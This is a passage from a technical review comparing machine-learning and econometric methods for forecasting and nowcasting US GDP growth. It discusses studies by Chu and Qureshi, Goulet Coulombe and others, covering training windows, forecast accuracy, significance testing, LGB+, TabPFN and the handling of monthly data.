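The third set adds the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index of business conditions to the nine series. This daily index combines weekly unemployment claims, monthly figures for jobs, industrial production, personal income and sales, and quarterly GDP. Chu and Qureshi averaged it by month and gave the models five monthly values. For example, they used the values for July to November 2020 to forecast the first quarter of 2021.

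Three methods appear only with the smaller sets. Supervised principal component analysis is related to the dynamic factor model but first discards predictors with weak links to GDP growth. Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, adds up a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of predictors. MIDAS, the mixed-frequency regression, needs a monthly series, so it appears only with the third set.

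### The effect of a 45-quarter training window

Chu and Qureshi used rolling windows of 60 quarters, 45 for training and 15 for validation, and forecast the four quarters after each window. They chose rolling windows to allow for changes in the economy, but this method discards a lot of data. By 2020, an expanding window would have contained more than 240 quarters.

An ordinary linear regression shows how much this matters. If its $p$ predictors are normally distributed and the quarters are independent, estimating the coefficients from $n$ quarters multiplies the RMSE, compared with knowing them exactly, by about

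$$\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}}$$

| Number of predictors | Increase in RMSE, 45 quarters | Increase in RMSE, 240 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 15% | 2% |
| 30 | 84% | 7% |

With 45 quarters, eight extra predictors must therefore contain a good deal of new information to be worth including.

A short window also limits what trees can learn. With the usual minimum of five quarters per leaf, a tree grown on 45 quarters has at most nine leaves. Few windows contain a severe recession. For example, a one-quarter-ahead forecast for the end of 2008 would come from a model trained on data from late 1993 to the end of 2004. The largest quarterly fall in GDP in those years was about 0.4%, so a random forest could not have forecast the fall of about 2% at the end of 2008.

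Chu and Qureshi describe using the 15 validation quarters only to choose settings, without refitting the model to include them. The model's coefficients or trees therefore depend on data that end almost four years before the forecast. Fifteen quarters are also too few to choose settings reliably. An RMSE calculated from 15 independent, normally distributed errors has a standard error of about 18% of its value, so the best-scoring settings may have scored best by luck. This is a bigger problem for networks and XGBoost, which have many settings, than for random forests.

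### Which methods did best

To follow accuracy over time, Chu and Qureshi calculated each method's errors in each of about 140 overlapping sub-samples of 100 quarters. The first 60 quarters of a sub-sample form its first window, which leaves 40 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. They chart the RMSE, MAE and out-of-sample $R^2$, and rank the methods mainly by the median and spread across sub-samples. The table summarises the rankings in the working paper.

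| Predictors | Best at one quarter ahead | Best at two to four quarters ahead | Less accurate or less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 series | Random forest, lasso, XGBoost, gradient boosting | Random forest, with gradient boosting and lasso close | Ridge and deep network; LSTM last |
| Nine series | Ridge and lasso, then random forest and supervised principal components | Random forest and supervised principal components | LSTM, XGBoost, gradient boosting, Prophet |
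| Nine series and ADS index | Ridge, lasso, supervised principal components, random forest and MIDAS, all similar | MIDAS, with random forest and supervised principal components close | LSTM, XGBoost, gradient boosting, Prophet |

The deep network, a feed-forward network with several layers, is hard to rank on the smaller predictor sets. With nine series, it did fairly well beyond one quarter ahead. With the ADS index added, it was among the better methods by RMSE but behind them by MAE at one quarter ahead.

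Random forest is the only method near the top in every row. Boosted trees drop out of the leading group when the predictors fall from 224 to nine. Chu and Qureshi argue that this happens because boosting combines many individually weak trees, which are more varied when there are many predictors. Ridge regression shows the opposite pattern because, unlike the lasso, it cannot drop weak predictors.

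The out-of-sample $R^2$ compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecast equal to average past growth:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y}_t)^2}$$

The $R^2$ is negative when the model is worse than the average. With 224 predictors, the charts extend down to about −3 at one quarter ahead and −8 at two. An $R^2$ of −3 means an RMSE twice that of the average, and −8 means three times. In some periods, therefore, at least one method did far worse than the average. Chu and Qureshi did not include a plain autoregression, so their comparison does not test whether the best methods beat the benchmark economists use most.

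The LSTM did badly on the large set, and Chu and Qureshi attribute this to the number of weights it has to estimate. With 225 inputs and ten hidden units, for example, an LSTM layer has 9,440 weights to estimate from 45 quarters. With ten inputs it has 840, which is still a lot. The LSTM usually did better with the small set. In sub-samples ending between about 2009 and 2019, it sometimes had a lower RMSE than the other methods.

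An LSTM's advantage is its memory of earlier quarters, which may be of little use in forecasting US GDP growth. In Chu and Qureshi's data, the correlation between growth in one quarter and growth one to ten quarters earlier is always below 0.4. Even with a correlation of 0.4, a linear forecast from one past quarter would explain only 16% of the variation in growth. Prophet, which models trend and seasonality, has a similar problem because growth in seasonally adjusted GDP has little of either.

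### The revised finding on forecast horizon

Chu and Qureshi divide methods into sparse ones, such as the lasso, which assume that only a few predictors matter, and dense ones, such as random forests and boosting, which use them all. In the working paper, they concluded that dense methods could beat the lasso on the large set at two to four quarters ahead, but not necessarily at one. According to the abstract of the published article, dense methods are instead "somewhat" better at short horizons and hard to tell apart from sparse methods at long ones. The published finding replaces the earlier one, so random forest's long-horizon lead in the table's first row should not count as evidence against the lasso.

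The evidence for the original claim was weak in any case. At the longer horizons, random forest and gradient boosting had RMSEs that varied less across sub-samples than the lasso's, but their median RMSEs could be slightly higher.

The published abstract also adds neural networks to its examples of dense methods and says that a large predictor set helps most at shorter horizons. It limits the finding about simple models with a high-frequency predictor, which now holds "at least for long-horizon forecast". Both versions conclude that ensembles can beat deep learning.

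Neither abstract explains the changes. Chu's code repository for the paper contains second versions of the forecasting scripts and what appear to be revised graphs, so the authors may have rerun the models. A main finding reversed between drafts that used the same data and methods, so it probably rested on small differences.

### Many weak predictors or a few strong ones

Whether sparse or dense methods should forecast better depends on how predictive power is spread across the predictors. Suppose there are 100 unrelated predictors on the same scale, and each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 1. In one case, a single predictor has a true coefficient of 5 and the other 99 have coefficients of zero. In the other, all 100 have a true coefficient of 0.5. The squared coefficients add up to 25 in both cases, so the predictors as a group are equally informative.

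In this setting, ridge multiplies every estimated coefficient by the same fraction, ideally 0.2. The lasso moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount, ideally about 2, and sets the smaller ones to zero. The table shows the expected sum of squared errors in the coefficients, where lower values mean better forecasts.

| | Ignore all predictors | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong predictor, 99 useless | 25 | 20 | 6.1 |
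| 100 weak predictors | 25 | 20 | 24.7 |

The lasso is far better when one predictor is strong. When all are weak, it does hardly better than ignoring them, because it cannot tell weak predictors apart from useless ones and discards most of both.

Economists disagree about whether economic data are better described by a few predictors or by many. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a Bayesian model that could either drop predictors or shrink their coefficients, and let the data determine the mixture. The results usually favoured a wide range of models, many of them with a large number of predictors, rather than one small model. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020), which examines how much this result depends on the model's prior assumptions, counts five of the six applications as not sparse.

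Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, offer a different explanation for the lasso's failures. From six economic datasets, they conclude that its main problem may be weak signals, even if only some of the predictors matter. They show in theory that ridge can learn from weak signals where the lasso does no better than a forecast of zero. According to an account by Chicago Booth, their business school, the lasso does well when strong and weak signals are mixed.

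Chu and Qureshi's large set of 224 predictors looks like such a mixture, since the lasso did well on it and ridge did badly. The success of random forests does not contradict this, because a forest can rely heavily on a few strong series and so is not clearly a dense method. Comparing ridge with the lasso is a cleaner test of dense against sparse methods. However, boosted trees did better with 224 predictors than with nine, so the weaker series probably contain some useful information.

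### One index and a small linear model

MIDAS used the ADS index as its only indicator. It predicts growth $h$ quarters ahead from past growth and the last three monthly values of the index:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h}=c+\sum_{i=0}^{p}\beta_i\,y_{t-i}+\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k x_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\theta_1k+\theta_2k^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}e^{\theta_1j+\theta_2j^2}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the index $k$ months back, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine all the monthly weights. For instance, with $\theta_1=-0.69$ and $\theta_2=0$, each month counts half as much as the one after it, giving weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. If the model includes growth from one past quarter, it has only five parameters to estimate.

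At one quarter ahead, this model was almost as accurate as ridge or the lasso with both the nine series and the index. At longer horizons, it had the lowest median RMSE of all the methods. Random forest with 224 predictors had a slightly higher median but less variation across sub-samples. Chu and Qureshi argue that the risk of overfitting grows with the horizon because the target quarter is less like the training data. They add that when the signal is weak, there is no reason to expect any particular kind of nonlinearity.

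The index is the output of a dynamic factor model, so the indicators had largely been combined before MIDAS was applied. The working paper did not test a random forest on the index, either alone or with all 224 series. The result shows that a good summary of recent conditions can make up for a simple model, but it does not separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

The timing of the data also both hurts and helps the index in this comparison. The models use GDP for the latest quarter, but the five index values in the test stop a month before that quarter ends. A forecaster would have had more recent values by the time GDP was released, so the test puts the index at a disadvantage. However, the index's past values are revised as new data arrive, so the version available in 2021 contains information that forecasters lacked at the time. Monthly data are even more useful for nowcasts.

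### How strong is the case against deep learning?

Ensembles beat networks most clearly in the case of the LSTM with 224 predictors, which forecast less accurately than every other method. The result is weaker elsewhere. With the nine series and the index, boosted trees, which are also ensembles, were in the lower group with the LSTM, while the deep network was sometimes near the top. The working paper is therefore stronger evidence for random forests over networks than for ensembles in general.

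The 140 sub-samples also provide less evidence than 140 independent ones would, because neighbouring sub-samples share 39 of their 40 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. The forecasts cover about 186 different quarters, from 1974 to 2020, which is enough for only four sub-samples with no forecasts in common. The boxes in the charts mostly show how accuracy varied between calm and turbulent periods, and are not margins of error for the difference between two methods.

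Overlap also gives some quarters more weight than others. The last quarter of 2008 is in the test period of 40 sub-samples, but the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic caused a much larger drop in GDP, is in three at most. The pandemic therefore has almost no effect on the median RMSEs. This prevents one extreme quarter from determining the ranking, but the ranking also provides little information about how well the models forecast such quarters.

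Chu and Qureshi chose not to use significance tests because they doubt that US GDP growth meets the standard tests' assumptions that the data behave in a stable way over time and that distant quarters are nearly unrelated. The concern is reasonable, but without a test it is hard to know whether a slightly lower median reflects more than chance. A Diebold-Mariano test on the full sequence of forecasts would have given a rough guide. Under the assumptions used earlier, it would detect a 10% difference in RMSE about 64% of the time with 186 quarters, compared with 19% for the 40 quarters in a single sub-sample.

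All the models also used revised data, as it stood in January 2021, although the working paper calls the forecasts "real-time". BEA revises GDP, investment and related series together, so the links between them may look closer in the revised data than in the first releases. The large predictor set also includes household and business balance sheets, which the Federal Reserve publishes more than two months after the quarter ends, well after the first GDP estimate. Using revised data could affect the comparison between predictor sets, though it may not favour trees over networks.

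The biggest limitation is the 45-quarter training sample, which is about as unfavourable to networks as a test on US data could be. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in a comparison for the International Monetary Fund, likewise attribute the poor results of complex nonlinear methods to short GDP series. Németh and Hadházi's networks had 200 training quarters, over four times as many. Network design also matters. In Shen and Xiu's simulations, networks with a penalty on squared weights were very good at learning nonlinear effects from weak signals. Chu and Qureshi list the number of layers and units, the learning rate and the dropout rate among the settings they tuned, but not such a penalty. In later tests on FRED-QD, with forecasts from 2007 to 2025, networks have more data to learn from.

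## United States: trees, networks and professional forecasters from 2007 to 2025

Goulet Coulombe's test of May 2026 trains every method on at least 184 quarters of data, about four times as many as in Chu and Qureshi's windows. With more data, the neural network no longer ranks near the bottom. For GDP growth, it has a lower error than the random forest in three of six comparisons and a higher error in the other three. The random forest has a lower error than LightGBM in all six. Ridge regression is more dependable than any of these three methods, but hardly any method differs from a simple autoregression by more than chance could explain.

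### How the test works

Goulet Coulombe forecasts quarterly growth in US real GDP one, two and four quarters ahead. The more than 1,500 predictors include the FRED-QD series, four lags of each, their moving averages over two, four and eight quarters, and four common factors with their own lags. The moving averages are useful for trees because one split on average growth over the past year can replace several splits on single quarters.

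Statistical agencies publish some of these series too late for a forecaster to use. Goulet Coulombe therefore shifts 37 of them, including measures of output, productivity and pay, by a quarter. The shift accounts for publication delays but not for revisions. The models appear to use revised data throughout, while the professional forecasters they are compared with had only the figures available at the time.

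The first test period has 51 quarters, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, and includes the financial crisis. The second has 13 quarters, from the start of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025. The gap between them leaves out the pandemic and the rebound, when a few extreme growth rates would have determined the ranking.

Goulet Coulombe trains the models on an expanding window of data that starts in 1961, but refits them only every eight quarters. Between refits, new data enter the forecasts while the coefficients, trees and network weights stay the same. The models used to forecast the crash of late 2008 were therefore trained on data up to early 2007. Those data included the deep recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, which were missing from Chu and Qureshi's training window for the same quarter.

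The benchmark is an AR(4). One of its competitors, the factor-augmented autoregression, adds common factors to past growth. Another, kernel ridge regression, is a nonlinear relative of ridge that forecasts from the similarity between quarters. With a Gaussian kernel, one of the two kinds in the test, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x_i)=e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/(2s^2)}$$

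$K$ is near 1 for a past quarter whose predictors resemble today's and near 0 for one whose predictors do not. A ridge penalty keeps the weights $\alpha_i$ small. In conditions unlike any in the training data, every $K$ is close to 0, so the forecast is close to average growth.

### Results for GDP growth

The table shows each method's RMSE relative to the AR(4). LGB+ and TabPFN are newer methods, explained below.

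| Method | 2007–19, h = 1 | 2007–19, h = 2 | 2007–19, h = 4 | 2022–25, h = 1 | 2022–25, h = 2 | 2022–25, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| LightGBM | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.88 |
| LGB+ | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| LGB+, alternating version | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
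| TabPFN | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

The forest beats the network two quarters ahead in both periods and one quarter ahead after 2022. The network does better in the other three columns. Ridge is the only method that beats the AR(4) in all six columns.

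For forecasts one quarter ahead before 2020, eight of the ten methods have ratios between 0.84 and 0.93. Ridge, at 0.91, is about as accurate as the forest and the network, so much of their gain over the AR(4) probably comes from the additional predictors and not from nonlinearity. The forest's relative MAE is 0.99, so its gain also depends on a few quarters with large errors. The relative MAE is 0.96 for the network and 0.88 for ridge.

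Few of these differences are statistically significant. Among the 60 comparisons with the AR(4) (ten methods in six columns), only the survey's forecasts four quarters ahead before 2020 are significantly better, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2.57. If every method were exactly as accurate as the AR(4), about one or two comparisons would still show a significant improvement by chance. The factor-augmented autoregression is significantly worse than the AR(4) two and four quarters ahead before 2020, as is the alternating version of LGB+ four quarters ahead in the same period.

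### What 13 quarters can show

Under the assumptions used earlier, the Diebold-Mariano test would detect a true 10% difference in RMSE about 23% of the time with 51 quarters and 9% of the time with 13, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. With 13 quarters, one model's RMSE would have to be almost 40% below the other's for the expected test statistic to reach 1.96.

Differences that large do appear four quarters ahead after 2022, where TabPFN's RMSE is 47% below the benchmark's. But no method's statistic in that column is above 1.03, which suggests that the gains come from a few neighbouring quarters. The MAE results also suggest this, as the forest's ratio rises from 0.65 for RMSE to 0.94 for MAE, and LightGBM's rises from 0.88 to 1.09.

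The likely cause is the benchmark. To forecast growth in the first quarter of 2022 four quarters ahead, an AR(4) uses growth from the second quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, which includes both the pandemic collapse and the rebound. Coefficients that suit ordinary quarters can produce absurd forecasts from such inputs. At one and two quarters ahead, the AR(4)'s inputs for the test period include neither the collapse nor the rebound. The last column therefore reflects the benchmark's failure more than its rivals' skill.

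Ridge's record after 2022 also looks weaker on absolute errors. Its relative MAE is 1.10 one quarter ahead and 1.07 two quarters ahead, although its relative RMSE is below 1 at both horizons.

### Recession signals that proved false

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022. Past increases of this kind had often preceded recessions, but this one did not. Goulet Coulombe finds that models made errors because they had learned the older pattern. LightGBM predicted a large rise in unemployment that never happened. In forecasts of industrial production, the output of nondurable materials, such as chemicals and paper, made the errors larger. This output usually falls sharply before recessions, but pandemic supply problems had disrupted that relationship.

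These diagnoses are for unemployment and industrial production, and there is no such breakdown for GDP growth. But the same signals could explain why most methods were less accurate than the AR(4) for GDP growth one and two quarters ahead. The AR(4) does not use interest rates or materials output, so those signals could not lower its forecasts. The signals could also explain LightGBM's poor result, since several false warnings at once can push a boosted forecast well below a random forest's.

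According to Goulet Coulombe, only the professional forecasters avoided predicting a recession, but their GDP forecasts were still less accurate than the AR(4)'s. The survey's RMSE was 20% higher one quarter ahead and 31% higher two quarters ahead. A forecaster can predict no recession and still greatly underestimate growth.

The pandemic had a separate effect on networks, which can be seen in a companion paper, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026). It includes forecasts of GDP growth by four more nonlinear methods. BART, or Bayesian additive regression trees, sums many small trees, here 250, as boosting does. DeepAR is an LSTM developed at Amazon. The hemisphere network has separate parts for predicting growth and its volatility, and the fourth method is an ordinary feed-forward network. The table gives RMSE relative to an autoregression, first for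 2007 to 2019 and then for 2007 to 2022 without 2020.

| Method | To 2019, h = 1 | To 2019, h = 4 | To 2022, h = 1 | To 2022, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeepAR (LSTM) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| Hemisphere network | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adding eight quarters from 2021 and 2022 changed the ordinary network's four-quarter-ahead result from 12% better than the autoregression to 46% worse. This failure is unsurprising, because the network's ReLU units extrapolate in straight lines and the pandemic had just produced inputs far outside the training range. Neither the trees nor the hemisphere network, which also uses ReLU units, had this problem, so the design of a network can matter as much as the choice between a network and trees.

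### Boosting with linear steps

LGB+ is Goulet Coulombe's answer to the difficulty that trees have with straight lines. Ordinary boosting adds a small tree in each round. LGB+ also prepares a linear step and keeps whichever of the two works better:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training quarters and compute the current forecast errors.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors.
3. From a random subset of predictors, pick the one most correlated with the errors, and fit a linear regression on that predictor alone.
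4. Test both candidates on the quarters left out of the subsample.
5. Add the winner to the forecast, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$.

In symbols, the update is

$$F_t(x)=F_{t-1}(x)+\begin{cases}\eta\,h_t(x) & \text{if the tree wins}\\[2pt] \eta\,(\hat{\alpha}+\hat{\beta}x_k) & \text{if the linear step wins}\end{cases}$$

The earlier six-quarter example shows how boosting can choose between a linear step and a tree, if it compares their errors over all six quarters. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first linear step lowers the sum of squared errors from 2.50 to 2.071, and the first tree would lower it to 2.083, so the algorithm chooses the linear step. In the second round, it chooses the tree, which lowers the sum to 1.725, compared with 1.727 for another linear step. The tree does better this time because the first linear step has already removed part of the straight-line pattern.

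Taking many small linear steps, each on one variable, approximates a lasso regression, so the linear part of LGB+ leaves out most predictors without an explicit penalty. The researcher does not have to decide in advance which effects are linear. The alternating version has no contest and instead adds one linear step after each block of trees, typically five to 20 trees long. With about 250 quarters of data, each contest depends on few left-out observations, which makes its result noisy. Goulet Coulombe suggests that the fixed schedule may do well because it avoids this noise.

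In the simulations described earlier, with 250 observations, LGB+ explained 27% of the variation when the true relationship was linear, more than LightGBM but less than linear regression. When the relationship had jumps and U-shapes, LGB+ explained 21%, more than either of the other two methods. This makes it a good compromise when the shape of the relationship is unknown.

The evidence for LGB+ is weaker when linear and nonlinear effects are mixed, although in principle this case suits it best. Goulet Coulombe writes that LGB+ was the only method to beat linear regression in this case when there were few data and the signal was weak. In the detailed results for 250 observations, however, LGB+ scored 24% and linear regression 25%. With twice the signal, LGB+ scored 40% and linear regression 39%. Each figure is an average over ten simulated samples, so one-point gaps mean little.

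For GDP growth, LGB+ beats ordinary LightGBM in four of the six columns and loses in the other two, which cover forecasts two and four quarters ahead before 2020. It beats ridge only in the last column, where the benchmark's failure distorts the ratios. Its best result is for unemployment one quarter ahead before 2020, with an RMSE 33% below the autoregression's. Unemployment changes slowly and new benefit claims predict it almost mechanically, so linear steps have a lot to capture, whereas GDP growth is much less closely related to its own past.

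### TabPFN, a network trained on artificial data

TabPFN avoids the problem of estimating many weights from few quarters, because its developers train it before the user supplies any data. The original version of 2022, which Goulet Coulombe cites, could only sort cases into classes. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, introduced a version that also predicts numbers, so the GDP test presumably used that version or a later one. Its training works as follows:

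1. Draw a random causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which.
2. Send random numbers through the graph. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
3. Choose some variables as predictors and one as the target, which gives an artificial data table, and hide some of the target values.
4. Adjust TabPFN's weights so that it predicts the hidden values from the rest of the table.

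Hollmann and colleagues repeated this with about 100 million artificial tables. The weights then stay fixed. To forecast GDP, the user enters the predictors and growth rates of past quarters together with the latest predictors, and one pass through the network produces the forecast. It approximates a Bayesian average,

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

where $D$ is the table of past quarters and $\phi$ is a rule that could have generated it. Rules count for more if they fit the past quarters well and if they are common among the artificial tables. The forecast will therefore be good only if GDP data resemble some of those tables. The network also ignores the order of the rows, so information about timing has to come from the lags and moving averages.

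TabPFN has a lower RMSE than the forest in five of the six columns, and a lower RMSE than the feed-forward network in five. The margins before 2020 are mostly small, and none of its gains over the AR(4) is significant. Still, it matched or beat networks and trees that Goulet Coulombe fitted to decades of US data.

A pretrained model can have an unfair advantage in a historical test. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. The training data may contain the values that the model later forecasts, or revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Training on artificial tables rules out the first kind, which is a clear advantage over language models, whose training text may describe how a past recession ended. Revised figures can still enter through the table the user supplies, but this problem affects every statistical model in the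 GDP test.

Real data could influence TabPFN indirectly in two ways. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by its developer Prior Labs, describes a separate variant trained further on 43 real datasets. For the standard version, Prior Labs trained about 100 models with different settings and compared them on an in-house validation collection. If that collection included US economic data, the chosen settings might suit later quarters slightly better. But about 50 settings contain far less information than the series themselves, so any leak this way is probably small.

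The version also matters because Prior Labs recommends at most 500 predictors for version 2 and 2,000 for version 2.5. The full set of predictors in the GDP test would exceed the limit for version 2 but not for version 2.5.

### Forests and professional forecasters

Nyman and Ormerod (2016) had compared a random forest with the professional survey a decade earlier, in *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*. They gave the forest only four kinds of data: a short-term and a long-term interest rate, the change in share prices, and the ratio of private debt to GDP. They forecast annualised quarterly growth from 1990 to 2016, using the software's default settings and an expanding window that began in 1970.

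One quarter ahead, the forest was no more accurate than the survey. Three quarters ahead, its forecasts explained about 15% of the variation in growth, compared with about 1% for the survey and for a linear regression on the same data. Six quarters ahead, the forest explained 9%. In the third quarter of 2007, it would have predicted that GDP would shrink at an annual rate of 2.6% in early 2009, when GDP actually shrank at a rate of 5.5%. But it predicted growth of 2.1% for the last quarter of 2008, when GDP fell at a rate of 6.3%. It gave no false recession warnings.

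The shares of explained variation somewhat overstate the forest's accuracy. Nyman and Ormerod obtained them by regressing actual growth on the forecasts, which corrects any constant bias or wrong scale after the event. The forest's forecasts had both problems, so its RMSE was worse than the shares imply. The warning about 2009 is also a single success. In Goulet Coulombe's test, the forest's four-quarter-ahead forecasts only matched the AR(4)'s before 2020, while the survey's RMSE was 7% lower.

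### How badly each method fails

Two methods with the same RMSE can differ in how much a user loses when they go wrong. To measure this, Goulet Coulombe borrows ratios that investors use for risky assets. They start from the same $d_t$ as the Diebold-Mariano test, the AR(4)'s squared error minus the method's. A positive value is a gain from using the method, and a negative value is a loss. Two of the ratios are

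$$\text{Omega}=\frac{\sum_t \max(d_t,0)}{\sum_t \max(-d_t,0)}\qquad\qquad \text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min(d_t,0)^2}}$$

An Omega of 2 means that total gains are twice total losses. The Sortino ratio divides the average gain by a measure of losses that gives extra weight to large ones. Neither ratio measures how often a method fails. The table shows Omega for GDP growth from 2007 to 2019.

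| Method | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.69 | 2.02 | 1.07 |
| LightGBM | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Feed-forward network | 2.22 | 0.47 | 1.56 |
| TabPFN | 2.40 | 1.19 | 2.51 |
| Ridge regression | 2.61 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 4.03 | 0.65 | 2.65 |
| Professional survey | 3.78 | 2.95 | 3.65 |

Only the survey has a high Sortino ratio at every horizon. One quarter ahead, the survey and the network have almost the same RMSE, but the survey's Sortino ratio is 1.80 and the network's is 1.09, because the survey's losses to the AR(4) were smaller relative to its average gain.

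Goulet Coulombe also describes tree-based methods as generally more robust than networks. For GDP growth before 2020, the forest is more robust than the network only two quarters ahead. The network has higher Omega and Sortino ratios at the other two horizons.

These ratios describe past performance but do not test its statistical significance. In the earlier invented example, model B beat model A in one crisis quarter and lost in the other 19. Its Omega relative to A would be 5.5, although the Diebold-Mariano statistic was only 0.83. The survey's good record did not last, and after 2022 its losses to the AR(4) were roughly three times its gains at one and two quarters ahead. Goulet Coulombe warns that ratios from so few quarters are only suggestive.

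The Edge Ratio compares each method with its best rival in each quarter. It divides the total margin by which a method wins by the total margin by which it loses, then multiplies the result by the number of rivals. If all methods were equally informative, the ratio would be about 1. Before 2020, LightGBM scored 0.93 one quarter ahead and 1.30 two quarters ahead, while the forest scored 0.00 and 0.07. The forest was more accurate overall but almost never gave the best forecast for a quarter. LightGBM sometimes did, by a wide margin, so it might still improve an average of several models.

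## United States: estimating growth in the current quarter

A nowcast can use data from the quarter it estimates, but only the monthly figures already available. The main difficulty for trees and networks is therefore using incomplete monthly data well.

In the broadest US test of neural networks and tree-based methods, an LSTM was more accurate than random forests and boosted trees. Part of its lead came from two pandemic quarters, and part from the way the test filled in missing months. Trees did better in a study that summarised the monthly data before giving them to the trees, and linear methods were among the best in a study with 257 predictors.

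### Putting monthly data into a quarterly model

GDP growth has one value per quarter and industrial production has three. The simplest way to fit them into one table is to average the three monthly growth rates, but this discards information about timing. If $x$ is an indicator's monthly growth rate, its growth from the first quarter to the second is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{3}x_{\text{Feb}}+\tfrac{2}{3}x_{\text{Mar}}+x_{\text{Apr}}+\tfrac{2}{3}x_{\text{May}}+\tfrac{1}{3}x_{\text{Jun}}$$

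April has the largest weight because a fall in April lowers the level in all three months of the quarter. A 1.2% fall in April lowers quarterly growth by 1.2 points, while the same fall in June lowers it by only 0.4 points. The average of the three monthly growth rates is −0.4% in both cases.

A second option is to give each month its own column. The model can then learn how much weight to give each month, but the table is wider. In *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, a study for the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, Hopp (2022) found that separate columns worked better than two ways of combining the months.

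One compromise combines each indicator's recent months using a few fixed patterns of weights. *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment* (Karagiannakis, 2025) takes these patterns from Legendre polynomials. The first pattern weights all months equally. The second runs from negative weights on old months to positive weights on recent ones, so it measures whether the indicator is speeding up. The third contrasts the two ends of the period with the middle. This reduces twelve months of data to three columns, from which the tree or regression selects.

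All these tables have gaps at the end, because agencies publish their data at different times. Forecasters call this the ragged edge. Hopp tried filling the gaps with each series' average, with forecasts from a small time-series model, and with an algorithm that infers missing values from the other series. The three gave similar results, so Hopp used averages, which take almost no computing time.

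Replacing missing monthly data with averages can make a tree useless early in the quarter. Suppose that a tree uses only June's industrial production, and forecasts GDP growth of −0.7% if production fell by more than 0.5%, and of 0.6% otherwise. In May there is no June figure, so the researcher enters the average, a rise of 0.2%. The tree then forecasts 0.6% even if production fell sharply in April. The forecast from a linear regression with a coefficient for each month would still change with the April figure.

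One solution is to first extract factors with a dynamic factor model, which can handle missing indicators. The trees then use a few complete factors instead of hundreds of columns with gaps. Another solution is to train a separate model for each stage of the quarter, using only the columns available at that stage.

An LSTM processes the months as a sequence and applies the same weights to each one, so it does not need a separate column for every month. The researcher still has to fill in any missing values at the end of the sequence.

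### Trees that start from factors

In *Nowcasting US GDP Using Tree-Based Ensemble Models and Dynamic Factors*, Soybilgen and Yazgan (2021) nowcast growth for the 75 quarters from the second quarter of 2000 to the end of 2018. They extracted factors from ten groups of financial and macroeconomic series and used these factors as predictors in random forests, boosted trees and bagged trees. Bagging, like a random forest, averages trees grown on bootstrap samples, but all the predictors are available at every split.

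Soybilgen and Yazgan found that tree methods usually beat linear dynamic factor models. The linear models also had the information in the indicators, so this is some evidence that the indicators' relationship with GDP growth is nonlinear. Factors from real variables, such as output and employment, influenced the trees' nowcasts more than factors from other groups of variables did.

The test includes the 2008 crisis but ends before the pandemic, so the trees were never tested on a quarter as extreme as those of 2020. The test is also too short to detect small gains reliably. Under the assumptions used earlier, a test of 75 quarters would detect a true 10% difference in RMSE only about 31% of the time.

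### Trees and networks on the same indicators

Hopp compared 12 methods in a pseudo-real-time test on the same data, which consisted of up to 28 monthly and quarterly indicators from an earlier study of nowcasting with dynamic factor models. The target was quarterly growth in three turbulent periods: 1972 to 1983, 2005 to 2010, and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021. The training data began in 1947 and ended just before each test period, which gave 100, 232 and 276 quarters.

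The benchmark is an ARMA model, an autoregression that also uses its own past errors. Another competitor, the Bayesian vector autoregression, predicts several series from the past values of all of them and shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting. The table gives RMSE relative to the ARMA model, first using data available in the last month of the quarter and then using data available two months later.

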